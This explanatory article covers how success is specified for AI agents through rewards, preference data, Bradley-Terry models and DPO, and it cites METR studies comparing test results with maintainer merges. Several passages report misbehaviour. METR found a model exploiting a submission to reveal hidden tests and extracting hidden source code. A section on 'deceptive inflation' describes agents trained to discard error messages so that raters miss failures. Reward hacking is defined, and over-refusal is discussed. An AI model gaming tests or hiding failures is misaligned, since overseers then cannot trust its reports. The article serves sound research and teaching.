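# Learning what counts as success for an AI agent: preference data, people in the training loop, and simulated users

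## What does it mean for an agent to succeed, and why is that hard to specify?

An AI agent is a system that takes several steps toward a goal by using tools, talking to people, or both. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads a request, issues a command to a tool such as a booking site or code editor, reads the result and picks the next step. Companies use agents to book travel, change software and handle complaints. Training an agent requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, but for much of this work nobody can write down the difference in advance.

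The usual method for learning from good and bad attempts is reinforcement learning. The agent acts by trial and error, each attempt earns a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard terms. At each step the agent observes a state (for a travel agent, the conversation so far and the latest search results), takes an action (a search, a question, a booking) and receives a reward, which may be zero at most steps. The rule by which the agent chooses its next action is its policy; here the policy is the trained model. The full record of one attempt, meaning what the agent saw, said and did, in order, is a trajectory. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory τ gives its return:

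R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less (at γ = 1 all rewards count equally). Training searches for the policy whose trajectories have the highest average return.

A designer has to supply the reward, and as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, success in many applications is hard to define formally or to measure. A single reward at the end also gives the agent little to learn from, so designers often add intermediate rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies success. Agents have then collected the intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and some have quit a game early to avoid losing points. This is called reward hacking, which means increasing the reward in a way that does not serve the designer's purpose.

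### One request, two trajectories

In an invented example, a traveller asks an agent to "move my flight home to Friday, as cheaply as you can". In trajectory A, the agent searches and immediately books the cheapest flight, which has a 35-minute connection. In trajectory B, the agent searches, asks whether a tight connection is acceptable, learns that the traveller would rather avoid one, and books a more expensive flight.

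Suppose the developer's reward comes from a script that checks, when the attempt ends, whether the traveller now holds a Friday booking, and gives 1 if so and 0 if not. Both trajectories earn the 1, but a discount factor below 1 makes their returns differ. With γ = 0.99, A books at its second step and has a return of 0.99. B's question delays its booking to the third step, which lowers its return to about 0.98. This small difference always favours booking without asking. With γ = 1, the two returns are equal and the reward favours neither trajectory, but the developer probably chose γ without thinking about connections.

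A stricter check does not help much. If the script also requires the lowest available Friday fare, A passes and B fails. If it instead requires at least an hour between flights, B passes and A fails, which is wrong for a traveller with hand luggage who knows the airport and wants the saving. How literally to take "as cheaply as you can" depends on the person who wrote it, who may not have considered the question until the agent raised it.

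### Four things called success

When people say an agent succeeded, they may mean that it passed a check, that someone preferred its work or rated it well, that it left the person better off, or that it stayed within what the person had authorised and what others may expect. A and B tie on the check as first written.

Approval depends on who gives it and when. A traveller who sees a low fare on the confirmation and didn't have to answer any questions may immediately give A the top rating. A stranger whose job is to compare the two transcripts may prefer B for its care, or may mark B down for spending more than the cheapest fare.

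Whether the agent left the traveller better off depends partly on whether the first flight lands on time on Friday. If it does, A got the traveller home for less money. If it lands half an hour late, the traveller may have to spend a night at the connecting airport and buy another ticket, regardless of how A was rated earlier in the week. Before the trip, one can only compare expected outcomes. A is the better bet when the saving exceeds the probability of missing the connection multiplied by the cost of missing it. If a miss costs 400 euros and happens one time in twenty, A has to save more than 20 euros. Missing the connection is far worse for somebody with a wedding to attend on Saturday morning, and no flight database holds that information.

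It is hard to say exactly what the traveller authorised in this case. The agent in A followed the price instruction exactly, but it also committed the traveller to a risk they didn't know about. The agent in B asked first, but if its question left out the price difference, it spent money that nobody had approved. An agent can also wrong a third party. If it claimed a student discount that the traveller had no right to, it would cheat the airline, even though the traveller would have the Friday booking at a still lower fare and might be delighted.

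### How often maintainers accept code that passes its tests

Software offers the best evidence on how much passing a check differs from being accepted by the people concerned, because open-source projects have both automatic tests and human maintainers. Maintainers decide whether to merge (accept) a pull request (a proposed change). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with maintainers' judgments.

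METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large repositories. Each issue had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent couldn't see the original human-written tests, and it passed them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests, one per task, and judged that none could be merged as is. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not correctly implement the core of the task. METR estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. The sample is very small, and the reviewers were METR staff who compared the agent's work with the human solution.

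The second study, METR (2026), fixed much of that. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 repositories. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the model receives the issue description and the codebase as it stood before the fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the model's patch: tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the repositories to review 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, without telling them which pull requests came from a model and which from a person. The maintainers could accept a change or send it back with a reason.

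The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore expressed every model's score as a share of that baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers merged 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, some over style and project standards and others because they found that the patch broke other code or had not fixed the issue.

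METR also estimated time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. These estimates are rougher than the merge rates because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

METR does not claim that the gap reflects a fixed limit on what models can do. The agents had a single attempt and no chance to respond to review, which human contributors nearly always get, and the newest model in the sample dates from 2025. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The 68% acceptance rate matters in its own right. Maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, even though they rated some 85% of them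 as at least four-fifths of the way to mergeable. This suggests that acceptance by a qualified person is also a noisy standard, mostly for changes that are nearly mergeable.

A patch can be refused for a flaw that no test of its present behaviour would catch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a coding benchmark built by Cognition, which also makes its own coding agent. One task asks for a new function that handles every warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each multi-line warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. For now, the output is the same as if every line had gone through the function. If somebody later changes where the function sends its messages, the first line of each warning will go to the new destination and the rest will still go to the error stream. Under the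 task's criteria, this is a reason to refuse the patch.

Whether a pull request is merged is also an imperfect measure of the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) draws on a manual review of 717 pull requests from agents and reports that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit involvement by a reviewer, so the credit for those belongs partly to a person. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analyzes 8,106 attempted fixes and attributes refusals and stalled requests to failing tests and incomplete repairs, but also to workflow and timing, which may have nothing to do with the quality of the code. Outside programming, too, a benchmark's automatic reward can disagree with users.

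Benefit to the person is harder to measure than acceptance. In 2025 METR reported that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools from early that year, when the best models could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Developers have since replaced those tools, and the measurement has become harder to repeat. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task.

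The clearest numbers on staying within the rules come from METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) found that the model often passed tasks by disallowed means. In one task it packed an exploit into an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests; in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, but the estimates from the same runs differ more than twentyfold depending on whether "success" includes keeping to the rules.

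### Where automatic checks work well

Tests are still useful. They run quickly, are easy to repeat and need no reviewer, so a training run can apply them to an enormous number of attempts. They are also fairly good at catching plainly broken work. When METR's maintainers looked at a small set of patches that had failed the SWE-bench tests, they found a valid patch for only one issue out of 27. METR had not picked those patches at random, so the true rate could be higher. OpenAI, in a review of flaws in coding benchmarks, warns that tests taken from pull requests can be overly strict, because they were written to validate one specific change and may reject other correct solutions.

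Checks work best when a requirement is definite and meeting it leaves evidence. Lu and colleagues use ordinary tests for behaviour and a simple command to see whether the project still builds. They run the agent's own tests on the original, unrepaired code, where a meaningful test must fail. They also check automatically that a patch stays within limits on which files it may touch and how many lines it may change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes a later version of the benchmark, adds that a run receives zero if the agent consulted internet sources that contain the solution. So a check can cover part of what a person has authorised, once somebody has written down the limit. For the traveller, a script can reliably confirm that the date and the name on the ticket are correct, that there is only one booking, and that the fare is below a stated cap. The script cannot set the cap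 or determine whether 35 minutes is enough.

### Three sources of feedback on the rest

Developers use judgements by people, or by models that stand in for them, to assess what checks leave out. In the most familiar kind, a comparison, a rater sees two replies or two trajectories and marks the better one. The rater is usually a paid stranger or a specialist, seldom the person the agent served, and often judges before anybody knows how things turned out. Developers then fit a preference model to these comparisons, use it to score trajectories that no rater has seen, and treat the score as the reward. Training a policy on a reward derived from human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

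People can also stay in the training loop and give feedback on the agent as it learns. Their feedback then concerns on-policy data, meaning attempts by the version currently in training, including mistakes that earlier versions never made. It may come from the traveller, an employee who oversees bookings or a subject expert. Kaufmann and colleagues list several forms of feedback, including corrections, advice on actions and free text. They also list implicit feedback, which developers infer from what users do or say next without asking for a rating, such as when a traveller cancels A's booking ten minutes later. Feedback can come during a task, just after it or once the consequences are known, so it can in principle reflect the missed connection.

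A simulated user is a model that plays the traveller. It sends the request, answers when the agent asks about connections, and sometimes rates the result at the end. Developers can observe the whole conversation and the final booking, and can run thousands of these conversations before any customer uses the agent. People contribute beforehand and indirectly, by writing the instructions that tell the model whom to play or the past user messages it learned from. If those instructions leave out how the traveller feels about a 35-minute connection, the model will still answer when the agent in trajectory B asks about it.

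## How do comparisons of behaviour become a measure of success?

A rater who sees two trajectories side by side can often pick the better one without knowing how good either is. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how RLHF usually works for language models. Developers first train a model to imitate good examples of the task. This starting model attempts each request more than once, and raters compare the attempts in pairs. Developers then fit a preference model to the raters' choices and use its scores to train the policy, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

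### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Whether it is better to ask people for comparisons or scores depends on the task. Scores out of 100 show how far apart two attempts are, and anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. Comparisons could therefore never produce better estimates than scores if people made the same random errors when comparing as when scoring. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out this assumption and reports experiments in which it did not hold. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that, across a variety of tasks, a single score was often much noisier than a single comparison, but comparisons gave more accurate estimates only when their own noise was low enough.

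Some of the noise arises because people use the same scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements as both scores and comparisons. On a scale of 1 to 5, the annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, while another did so in 81%. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when it was based on comparisons, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when it was based on scores. This gain is modest, but it is consistent with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

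A comparison carries very little information. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this makes it easy for a preference model to attribute a choice to the wrong feature. A rater who picks trajectory B may have liked the question, the longer connection or the wording of the confirmation, but the record shows only that the rater chose B.

### Fitting a score to the choices

People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons of chatbot replies after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. It therefore makes sense to treat a choice as probabilistic, with the odds closer to even when the two attempts are closer in quality.

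The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, does this with one score per attempt:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of A and B. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Kaufmann and colleagues explain the formula with a model in which each option has a true value, a rater perceives that value with random error, and the rater picks whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly.

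Suppose A, the immediate cheap booking, scores 1.2, and B, where the agent asked first and the booking cost more, scores 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 0.73.

To find scores that match the data, developers minimise a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each recorded choice:

loss = −log P(the recorded choice)

With the natural logarithm, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater picked A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater picked B. A less expected choice gives a larger loss and so moves the scores further. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 73 pick A. The average loss is 0.69 with a score gap of 0, 0.58 with a gap of 1.0, and 0.67 with a gap of 2.0. The best fit is a gap of about 1.0. If all 100 had picked A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and no finite gap would be best. Developers commonly add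 a term to the loss that discourages very large gaps.

In practice, the scores come from a neural network that reads the request and the attempt and produces a single number. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often build this network by adding a scoring layer to the starting model. Fitting changes the network's weights, so the network can also score attempts that no rater has compared. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models in this way on a public collection of human choices between chatbot replies. None reached 0.74 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. People often reverse their own choices, so some of that shortfall is probably due to the data.

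### Why only differences in score have a meaning

Adding 5 to both scores gives A 6.2 and B 5.2. The gap is still 1.0, so every prediction stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding an amount that depends only on the request changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy under the drift penalty. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but this is only a convention.

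So a score of 1.2 does not mean that A succeeded. If the agent had booked the wrong day in both trajectories, raters would still have picked one, and that one would still have the higher score. A's 1.2 is also not comparable with a 0.9 that an agent earned for handling a complaint. This does little harm in training, where the policy only has to choose between attempts at the same request. But a company that wants to let the agent book without review above a certain score needs outside evidence to decide what that score should be.

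The size of the gap is also ambiguous. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a version of the model that multiplies the gap by a coefficient for the rater's precision, and comparisons alone cannot separate the gap from the coefficient. A gap of 1.0 could reflect a large difference that raters judged carelessly or a small one that they judged carefully. It could also mean that 73 out of 100 people firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. Developers usually fit one score to the whole group, and that score ranks A higher even if the traveller who wants to avoid a tight connection prefers B.

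### The penalty for drifting

The preference model learned from attempts by the starting model, so its scores are most reliable for attempts of that kind. If training moves the policy far away, it may find attempts with high scores that no rater would like. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, therefore subtracts a penalty from the score:

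training reward = r(τ) − β log(π(τ) / π_ref(τ))

Here r(τ) is the score of trajectory τ, π(τ) is the probability that the current policy produces it, and π_ref(τ) is the probability that the starting model would produce it. β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the penalty equals β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. For an agent, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on its own messages and commands, because the booking site's responses have the same probability under both models and cancel out.

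Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to produce A. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23 and A's reward falls from 1.2 to 0.97. If the policy had become a million times as likely to produce A, the penalty would be 1.38, which is more than A's score of 1.2. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy may converge on a single high-scoring answer.

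β also determines how strongly the policy favours the majority's choice when raters disagree. The best policy under this reward multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model produced only A and B, equally often, and A scores 1.0 higher. With β = 1, A becomes 2.7 times as likely as B, so the trained agent books immediately 73% of the time, matching the raters' vote, and otherwise asks about connections. With β = 0.1, A becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and the agent almost never asks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes both keeping β constant and adjusting it during training to hold the drift at a chosen level.

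### Training on the choices directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate preference model. Since the best policy follows from the scores by a known formula, one can run the formula backwards and recover the scores from the policy. An attempt's score is then β log(π/π_ref) plus an amount that depends only on the request. That amount is expensive to compute, but it cancels when one attempt's score is subtracted from another's. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss gives:

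loss = −log σ(β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)])

Here w is the attempt that the rater chose, l is the one the rater rejected, and σ(z) is again 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the implied score gap is 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Training repeats such adjustments over the recorded pairs, without sampling new attempts. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the drift penalty remains because the loss measures every probability relative to the starting model.

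In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue. None of these tasks involves tools or a long series of actions. Oprea and Bâra point out that developers can also use a separate preference model to rank or filter new outputs, and can audit it independently of the policy.

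### From single replies to trajectories

A chatbot's reply can get one score, but an agent's trajectory has many steps, so the usual approach is to give each step a reward and put the sum into the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters can then compare whole trajectories or shorter segments. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, longer segments give raters more context but make it harder to tell which step led to the judgement, while step-by-step feedback is easier to learn from but tedious to give.

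Comparing whole trajectories only provides information about their total scores. B's score of 0.2 could be 0.2 for the search, −0.5 for the question and 0.5 for the booking, which would make the question a mistake. It could also be 0.2, 0.5 and −0.5, which would make the expensive booking the mistake. Both splits predict the same choice between A and B, so telling them apart requires comparisons with other trajectories, such as one that asks and then books the cheap flight.

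Whole trajectories can also be hard to compare. A and B are easier because they started from the same request and have only a few steps each. Two long conversations soon move on to different topics, and a rater may have no sensible way to say which was better.

### DeepMind's marks of progress and regress

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) addresses this problem in a simulated 3D house. For five minutes, one person, the setter, gave instructions or asked questions, and a solver carried out the instructions or answered. The team first trained an agent to imitate human solvers, then recorded people setting tasks for it. The recordings were hard to compare because each had its own room layout, dialogue and tasks, and even recordings that started identically could quickly diverge.

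The team therefore asked raters to watch one recording at a time and mark the moments when the solver moved towards the goal or away from it. If the setter had asked for a tissue roll in the bathtub, picking up the roll counted as progress and dropping it on the floor as regress. Relevant questions also counted as progress, such as a solver that had to put a ball in a box asking whether the setter meant the white one or the red one, so B's question about the connection would earn a positive mark. Raters made about 14 marks per episode, and the team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes. Most episodes had only one rater.

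To use the marks, the team treated each one as a comparison between two moments of the same episode. A network assigned a utility U(t) to everything that had happened up to time t. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the model was:

P(t₂ preferred to t₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(t₂) − U(t₁))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to moments instead of trajectories, which the team called inter-temporal Bradley-Terry. The fit treated the later of two moments as preferred if all the marks between them were positive, and the earlier one if all were negative. It skipped intervals with both kinds of mark, and where there were no marks it pulled the two moments' utilities together. The team also made artificial failures by pairing a recording with an instruction from another episode or replacing the solver's words with an unrelated utterance. These examples taught the network that the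 same behaviour can be right for one request and wrong for another.

The reward at each step was the change in utility, U(t+1) − U(t). Suppose utility starts at 0, rises to 0.6 when the agent picks up the roll, drops to 0.1 when it lets go and reaches 1.5 when the roll is in the bathtub. The rewards are 0.6, −0.5 and 1.4, which add up to 1.5, the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up the roll and dropping it, as long as utility returns to the same level each time.

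The team then trained the agent on this reward while continuing to train it to imitate people. During this stage, the team replayed the setter's side of old recordings instead of using live participants, while the agent acted freely. A replayed setter cannot react, so an agent that asked "the white or the red one?" would hear whatever the person had said next in the original recording. The agent could therefore earn a reward for asking a good question but could not learn to use the answer.

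For the final test, people set tasks for the agent live and judged whether each interaction succeeded. The agent succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained by imitation alone, and it finished faster. The paper gives that rate as both 92% and 93% of the human success rate, so people in the same role succeeded about 96% of the time. On one automatic test, placing one object next to another, the extra training roughly doubled the success rate. The agent also did better than an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many parameters.

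The team also trained agents on hand-written reward scripts for six simple tasks. These agents did well on the scripted tasks but badly when people judged them on 162 scenarios taken from real interactions. The learned reward was much more useful than the scripts for requests in people's own words. The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions, so the result may apply less well to agents that work mainly through language.

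The method relies on people recognising progress. The team warned that raters may favour easy, local judgements, and that the resulting agent may avoid a step that looks like a setback even when the goal requires it. For example, a rater may well mark cancelling a traveller's old booking as a step backwards, even when the new booking can't go through until the old one is cancelled. The model also gave every mark the same weight, so a small misstep counted as much as a disastrous one.

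### Finding the decisive step in software

Software agents have an advantage over robots because developers can often save the environment's state and return to it. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses this to turn the outcome of a whole trajectory into a judgement about one step. As a model attempts a task, the method saves the state at several decision points. From each point, it tries different next actions and lets the same model continue to the end. If two actions from the same point lead to different verified outcomes, they become a preference pair for DPO. Everything before the decision is identical, so the difference in outcome is good evidence about the action, although a single continuation may also fail because of something that happens later.

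The method needs an outcome that a program can verify. The script that only checks for a Friday booking passes both A and B, so the method would produce no pair for the decision that matters to the traveller.

*Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses a language model to compare tools without running the alternatives. The model receives the task, the steps so far, the tool the agent actually used next, and a plausible alternative. It predicts a short continuation for each tool and judges whether that continuation would complete the task. The main setup repeats this five times and uses the judgements to estimate each tool's value. This works even when nobody can restore the earlier state, but the estimates depend on how accurately the model predicts what would have happened.

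### Written criteria and judge models

Many comparisons now come from judge models, language models that read two attempts and pick one. People then contribute mainly by writing the criteria. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two steps in this direction. One is to ask human raters to judge each of several written rules separately, and the other is to have a language model produce the feedback from such rules. For the flight request, a criterion might read: "Prefer the attempt that asks before accepting a connection of under an hour, unless the traveller has already agreed to one." Whoever writes that criterion now decides how literally to take "as cheaply as you can".

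Researchers disagree about how detailed the criteria should be. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses separate criteria for different kinds of task, such as planning quality and recovery from errors. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) instead give their judge a short general instruction, because they consider detailed hand-written criteria brittle. Their judge compares complete trajectories for the same task and picks the one that is safer and more appropriate. They argue that a single score tends to hide when an agent went wrong. For example, one agent may refuse a malicious instruction immediately, while another follows it for several steps and then stops. Neither completes the harmful task, so they may get similar scores, but a judge that compares them directly can prefer the early refusal.

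Agarwal and colleagues use the judge's choices as a reward without fitting a Bradley-Terry model. For each task, the agent makes four attempts, and the judge compares all six pairs. An attempt gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie. If one attempt beats the other three, two tie with each other and the last loses to all, they earn 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0 points. Like Bradley-Terry scores, these points are relative, so the best of four bad attempts can still earn 3. The full reward also includes points for correct formatting and a penalty for long outputs.

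On a benchmark of harmful requests, training cut the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4 had been very cautious before training. Its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, while its refusals of harmless requests fell from 43% to 19%. The method also adds an explicit safety check before actions, so these figures do not show how much of the change came from the comparisons.

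How developers select pairs can matter as much as the choice of judge. *FinTrace* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare a model's trajectories on financial questions with reference trajectories, shuffling their order because judges can favour a position. It then keeps only the pairs in which the reference won, discarding ties and pairs in which the model did better. This gives a cleaner signal for DPO, but the model cannot learn from these data when its own approach was better than the reference. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models for tool use, instead balances its sample to include both weak and strong preferences.

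Developers can also fit the judge to human choices. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025), a judge writes out its reasoning about each response before giving a verdict. The human data contain only the final choice, with no labels for which reasoning was right. The method therefore trains the judge, across the different lines of reasoning it might produce, to make the recorded human choice more probable under the Bradley-Terry model. Reasoning that leads to the human choice becomes more likely, whether or not the rater reasoned that way.

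## Where does a preference model misjudge success?

A preference model can reproduce its raters' choices almost perfectly and still misjudge an agent. The formula that converts choices into scores may be wrong, the raters may have missed part of what happened, or the people in the data may have wanted different things. Training the agent to maximize the score then magnifies any errors in it.

### Rewards collected or decisions made

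The usual formula for trajectories assumes that raters tend to pick the segment with the larger sum of rewards, or partial return. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare this with a formula that uses regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

regret of a step = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the highest expected return the agent could still get from state s. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a segment is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over its steps, which is zero if every decision was the best one.

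The study used a simple driving game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the destination is six moves away, so driving straight there earns 44. In one segment, the vehicle makes three moves in the opposite direction and collects two coins. In the other, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects none.

| Segment | Partial return | Best return still available | Regret |
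|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the destination, two coins | −1 | 41 | 4 |
| Towards the destination, no coins | −3 | 47 | 0 |

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 88% of raters will pick the detour if they choose by partial return, and that 98% will pick the direct route if they choose by regret. If raters choose by regret but the developer fits a model that assumes partial return, the reward must be fitted to their choices using only what happened inside the segment, so the model may treat coins as harmful. In the flight example, a question about the connection adds no reward by itself, and a rater who approves of it is judging the decision to ask.

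The formulas also differ in how they treat luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a third formula, which scores a segment by how much it changed the agent's expected return, including changes due to chance. If the agent books a 35-minute connection and the flight happens to land on time, the on-time landing raises the score under this formula. Regret depends only on whether the booking was sensible given the odds.

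All three formulas rank complete trajectories the same way when the trajectories start from the same state and the environment is deterministic, because no reward remains to be earned after they end. The formulas also agree when the agent makes only one decision, and most RLHF for language models treats a reply as a single decision. The problem therefore mainly affects agents whose raters compare partial trajectories or whose results depend on chance.

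According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a 2022 study by Knox and others found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and produced reward functions closer to what people wanted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people choose, so that their choices fit a chosen formula. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the interface displayed each segment's partial return or its regret. In another, the researchers taught ten people per group to work out one of the two quantities. Both methods moved choices significantly towards the intended formula. Changing only the wording of the question helped less consistently.

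Reward functions learned from the choices of people who had been taught about regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from untrained people's choices. Teaching people about partial return also changed their choices, but the resulting reward functions did comparatively poorly. Teaching people about regret in one game had no measurable effect on their choices in another, which the researchers suspect was due to fatigue. But the untrained group in that test already followed regret more closely than the group taught about partial return followed partial return.

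Regret is therefore the better starting point, although it is harder to use. The developer has to re-estimate the best achievable return each time the fitted reward changes, unless they use a method that learns the policy directly from the choices. The researchers also taught everybody the true reward function beforehand so that they could check the results, which is impossible for a traveller whose wishes are still unknown.

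### An error that the log omits

Raters can only judge what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses agents that have full access to a computer while their raters read only a log. In the paper's main example, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

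The following values are invented. They assume that a rater who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 10% chance the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance it never tried.

| What happened | What the log contains | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success message | 5 | 5 |
| Installation failed, error kept | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error discarded | Nothing | −6 | −0.6 |
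| Agent never tried | Nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

If the installation works 60% of the time, an agent that leaves errors in the log has a true average value of 1.0, and the rater also values it at 1.0. An agent that discards errors has a true average of only 0.6, because the user cannot see what went wrong, but the rater values it at 2.76. RLHF will therefore teach the agent to discard errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the rater would have to be at least 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training favours whatever raises the score.

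An overly suspicious rater causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves the log empty, but the agent can choose to produce a detailed log that the user would rather not read. If the rater tends to assume that an empty log means the agent skipped the installation, training favours producing the detailed log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real value to avoid looking worse than it is. A travel-booking agent might similarly send a page of fare comparisons to prove that it had searched.

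The main theorem says that these are the only two ways to go wrong under the paper's assumptions. Each situation must always produce the same observation, and the raters must provide unlimited comparisons. The argument starts from an identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose RLHF produces a policy that looks better to raters than the best policy but is actually worse. The difference has to come from the last two terms, so the policy must have increased the overestimate, reduced the underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem, because it learns from the same choices.

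Showing raters more of the log works when the log is short, but an agent may produce thousands of lines, and a rater with access to all of them may not read them. Another option is to include the rater's beliefs in the model of how they choose. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four. The corrected method learned the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those three results to luck.

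The remaining failure is a limit of the method, because a developer can never learn from comparisons of logs how much worse it is for the agent to discard errors. A successful installation produces the same log either way. More comparisons of this kind do not help, even if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes. It seems more practical to combine many quick judgements of logs with fewer, more laborious ones by people who can inspect the machine, an approach that Lang and colleagues also mention.

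### The traveller's situation is missing

Even raters who see everything the agent did may not know whom it was working for. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, their priorities or the situation they had in mind.

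Suppose 100 travellers each choose between trajectories A and B for their own trip. Sixty have flexible plans and would gain 1 from the cheap, tight connection in A. The other 40 have something important to attend and would lose 10. If everybody picks what is better for them, A wins 60 to 40, and the fitted score puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the average effect of choosing A is:

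(60 × 1 − 40 × 10) / 100 = −3.4

The vote shows which option each person preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Random errors in the choices can reveal some of this, since people make more mistakes when little is at stake. If each traveller chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with these gains and losses, the 60 would pick A 73% of the time, and the 40 would almost never pick it. A would then get about 44% of the vote, and B would correctly rank higher, but by 0.25 instead of 3.4.

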